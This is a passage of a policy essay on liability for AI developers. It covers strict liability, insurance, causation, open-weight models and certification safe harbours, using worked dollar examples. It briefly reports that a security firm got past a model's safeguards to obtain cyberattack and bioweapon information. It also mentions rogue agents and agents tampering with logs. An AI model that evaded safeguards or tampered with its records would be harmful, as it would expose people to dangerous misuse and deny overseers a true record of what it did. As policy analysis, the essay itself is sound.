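Under strict liability, a developer owes the same damages however careless its rivals are. In negligence, by contrast, judges and juries may look to industry custom when they cannot calculate the risk. But competition can still raise the cost of care under strict liability. If a precaution costs a developer $3 million and saves it $5 million, the developer gains by taking it. If the precaution also delays the release and sends $4 million of business to a faster rival, it costs $7 million in total and is no longer worthwhile for the developer. A strictly liable rival would face the same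 choice, so both might skip a precaution that would leave both better off if both took it. Strict liability therefore removes the competitive pressure to skip a precaution only when the precaution causes little delay or its benefits are large enough to outweigh the lost business.

The careless company saves $3 million by skipping the precaution but takes on $5 million in extra expected payments, which should make its product more expensive over time. This helps careful developers if customers can wait for the price difference to appear, but less if the first company to release a model keeps the market.

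### Shavell's objection

In a 1986 article, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed what happens when the company cannot pay, which he called the "judgment-proof problem". If the developer in the example is worth only $100 million, it can lose no more than that, whatever harm it causes. Its expected payment is $1 million without the precaution and $500,000 with it. It would have to spend $3 million to save $500,000, so it does not take the precaution, even though doing so would still be worth $5 million to everyone else.

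The developer has enough reason to take care only if halving the chance of the harm saves it at least $3 million, which requires assets of at least $600 million. The leading developers are worth far more, but catastrophes can be larger too. Society should be willing to spend up to $5 billion for the same 0.5-point reduction in the chance of a $1 trillion harm, but a developer worth $100 billion would spend no more than $500 million. Strict liability would lead that company to take cheap precautions and neglect expensive ones, such as a long delay.

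Wealthy companies can also create the problem deliberately by placing risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, or by buying it from a start-up. A law could make the parent company pay. It could also impose criminal penalties, because an executive can be imprisoned even if the company has no money left. This is an argument for the prison terms that Murphy mentioned. But most people would consider it unjust to imprison someone who had taken every reasonable precaution, so criminal liability for serious offences generally requires fault, and the court would again have to examine what the developer did.

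### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require the developer to insure itself for the full $1 billion. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. The developer would then spend $3 million on the precaution to save $5 million in premiums, even though it is worth only $100 million. A careless developer would also pay the higher premium every year, whereas a court can make the developer pay only after a disaster, which matters less to managers who expect to have left by then.

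If the insurer can't see whether a developer has taken the precaution, it must charge careful and careless developers the same premium. The developer then gains nothing from taking care, and would even lose the $500,000 that it saved when it was uninsured. Insurers would therefore have to inspect developers, require particular tests or refuse cover to those that failed them. These are process standards again, but the insurer has its own money at risk and can change its requirements faster than a legislature can.

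The amount of cover also matters. If the law required only $300 million, the developer and its insurer together could pay at most $400 million. The precaution would then reduce their expected payments by $2 million, so neither would find it worth the $3 million cost. Legislators may still choose a low figure because insurers will be reluctant to sell more cover.

Their reluctance would be reasonable. A motor insurer can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of earlier drivers, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. If one insurer put the chance of the $1 billion harm at 0.1% and another at 2%, the first would charge $1 million and the second $20 million. A developer would buy from the first, even though its estimate might be wrong.

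Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that copies of a model share its defects, so one flaw can reach every deployment at once. An insurer that covered 1,000 businesses using the same model might receive 1,000 claims in a week. The government could promise to cover losses above a certain level, but unless it charged developers for that promise, they would again have no reason to prevent the largest harms.

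### A process duty alongside liability

A regulator could instead order the developer to take the $3 million precaution. The precaution already saves the company $500,000 in expected liability, so the expected penalty for refusing only has to exceed $2.5 million. With a 50% chance of detection, a $6 million fine would be enough, and a company worth $100 million can pay it. The fine does not need to match the harm because the regulator can impose it whenever it catches the developer skipping the precaution.

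This works only for precautions the regulator knows about. The developer would have no additional reason to look for the engineer's $200,000 change, whereas liability would give it one if the company were rich enough to pay. Shavell argued in 1984 for combining regulation and liability because each can offset some of the other's weaknesses. For AI, a sensible combination would set minimum safeguards for the harms that a developer could not pay for and use strict liability to encourage it to do more. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for AI agents, calls for further research into combining approaches.

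### Proving that the model caused the harm

Under strict liability, the bank does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but it must still show that the thief used the model and that the model made a difference. This could be difficult if the thief deleted the conversation or was experienced enough to find the weakness without help. The Joint Committee on Human Rights report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists the difficulty of identifying the cause of harms among the problems with existing protections.

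If victims could prove their case only 40% of the time, even a very rich developer would save just $2 million in expected damages by taking the $3 million precaution, and would skip it. Victims would have to succeed at least 60% of the time to make it worthwhile. Courts could correct for this by multiplying damages. With a 40% success rate, damages of 2.5 times the harm would restore the incentive, though some developers would then pay for much more harm than they caused and others for much less. A legislature could also require courts to presume causation once the victim had shown that the model gave relevant help, unless the developer disproved it.

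Good records would make both remedies less necessary, but strict liability gives developers a reason not to keep them. Kierans and colleagues argue that comprehensive documentation lowers responsible developers' exposure to liability. That is plausible under negligence law, where a developer can use a test report to prove it took care. Under strict liability, care is no defence, so the same records mostly help victims show that the model was involved. The law would therefore need to impose a separate duty on developers to keep logs and protect them from tampering, including by the agents.

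A model's output can also have several causes. The developer trained the model, another company may have connected it to a payment system, and a customer may have given it a foolish instruction. Singhal argues that responsibility should depend on people's knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. This is a reasonable way to divide liability, but it would bring back much of the inquiry into conduct that strict liability was supposed to avoid. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is simpler. Singhal explains that it treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers, and widens the set of operators whom victims can hold liable, so a victim can choose a defendant who is able to pay.

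### Misuse by customers

Many people would find it unfair for a developer to pay for a robbery that a thief committed. Nobody expects the maker of a crowbar to compensate burglary victims. The usual reply is that the developer can do more than a toolmaker to prevent the crime, by refusing requests, watching for suspicious patterns and closing accounts, and that the thief probably cannot repay the bank. This reply is stronger when the model gave the thief an ability he did not have than when it gave him information he could have found in a library book.

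Kahn warns that liability for misuse could also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay when a bank's software supplier misused its model might prefer to sell the bank software directly, because it could then control how people used the model. This could make the model safer, but it would leave customers with fewer independent suppliers.

### Open-weight models

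A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot close accounts or watch for suspicious requests. Strict liability would make it pay for misuse it could not stop after release. Kahn lists damage to open-source development among the possible drawbacks of strict liability. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models improve defence and transparency.

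A supporter of strict liability could answer that the developer had control before the release. If a dangerous model cannot be recalled, the prospect of paying damages should make its developer think harder about publishing it. But because the developer gives the model away, it cannot recover the cost of liability from users. If publication brought the public $20 million in benefits, caused $5 million in expected harm and earned the developer $1 million, a developer liable for the harm would withhold a model that was worth publishing. A subsidy or a cap on liability could address this, though someone would have to judge which open-weight models should qualify.

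Liability is harder to enforce against foreign developers. 葉 reports that the British security firm Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A judgment against such a company would be worth little if the company had no assets in the country where it lost. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would require foreign providers to register. Registration could help victims sue, but it would not by itself ensure that the company paid.

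At the Senate hearing, several Republicans worried that regulation would help China overtake the United States. This objection seems weaker against strict liability than against a compulsory pause, since a developer may continue at any speed if it can pay for the harm it causes. American companies would still bear more of the cost if courts could collect only from them. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China would tolerate rogue agents in its tightly controlled economy, so Chinese developers may face other restrictions.

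### Harms too large or too late to compensate

Some harms have no meaningful price. A developer cannot compensate people who have died, and after a large enough disaster there may be no functioning court to hear a lawsuit. Other harms could take decades to appear, and the developer may have closed by then. Compulsory insurance helps with losses somewhat larger than the developer's assets, but no insurer could cover the deaths of millions of people.

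Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts make developers pay for these risks in advance, through cases about smaller accidents. Suppose a weakness in a model's safeguards leads to 1,000 minor incidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe. In a case about one minor incident, a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, that incident's share of the larger risk. This would give the developer a reason to fix the weakness before it led to a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for.

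The right surcharge depends on a ratio that nobody can yet measure. If the ratio were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the surcharge should be $10 million instead of $1 billion. Punitive damages also usually require serious misconduct, so legislators might have to change the law. Even a rough surcharge might encourage more care than none, but a developer would be far more likely to hide a minor incident if admitting it could cost $1 billion. For harms that no payment could repair, the power to stop a release, which the Commons committee also wants, seems more useful than a lawsuit.

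### A safe harbour for certified developers

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes almost the opposite of strict liability. Developers could voluntarily seek certification from private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, which would certify those that met a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would be immune from tort claims, such as negligence, over customers' misuse of their models.

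Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball doubts a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and he hopes competition would reveal which approach worked best. The bodies would oversee a whole company, including its internal models and research practices, so they could notice dangers that a check before release would miss. They could also pass safety information between rival companies, which might violate antitrust law by sharing it directly.

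The safe harbour would not protect a developer from consumer-protection claims such as Florida's. It also would not cover an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion, because no customer had misused the models. A certified developer would therefore still have a reason to contain its own tests. But if a customer used the developer's models to rob a bank, the bank could sue only the customer.

Whether this would reward safety depends on what the certifier checks. The developer in the earlier example can spend $3 million to halve an expected harm of $10 million. In this version, all the harm comes from misuse and the developer could pay for it. A strict certifier charges $1 million and makes sure the developer takes the precaution, so the developer spends $4 million in total and the expected harm falls to $5 million. A lenient certifier also charges $1 million but asks only for documents. The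 developer spends $1 million, takes no precaution and has the same legal protection, while the expected harm stays at $10 million and falls entirely on other people.

If developers could choose freely, most would pick a lenient certifier, especially if a rival had already done so. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. Any such safeguard works only if the government can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one. For frequent misuse, it could do so fairly easily by comparing how often independent testers got past each developer's protections. But for rare catastrophes, it would have little to compare except the certifiers' procedures, which could look equally thorough on paper.

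Even a strict certifier would weaken the main economic advantage of liability. Suppose a developer discovered another precaution that would cost $1 million and cut the expected harm from $5 million to $2 million. A strictly liable developer would take it, but a certified one would gain nothing by doing so unless its certifier found out about the precaution and required it. Partial protection from liability would preserve some of the incentive. If certified developers still paid for half of the harm from misuse, they would have reason to take the precaution because it would save them $1.5 million, more than its $1 million cost.

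The safe harbour also needs a credible threat of liability for developers outside it. If negligence claims were so hard to win that a careless, uncertified developer expected to pay only $2 million for misuse, it would pay $1 million for the lenient certificate but not $4 million to satisfy the strict certifier. Weak liability would therefore attract developers mainly to certificates that required paperwork, while strict liability for uncertified developers would make even a demanding certificate worth having.
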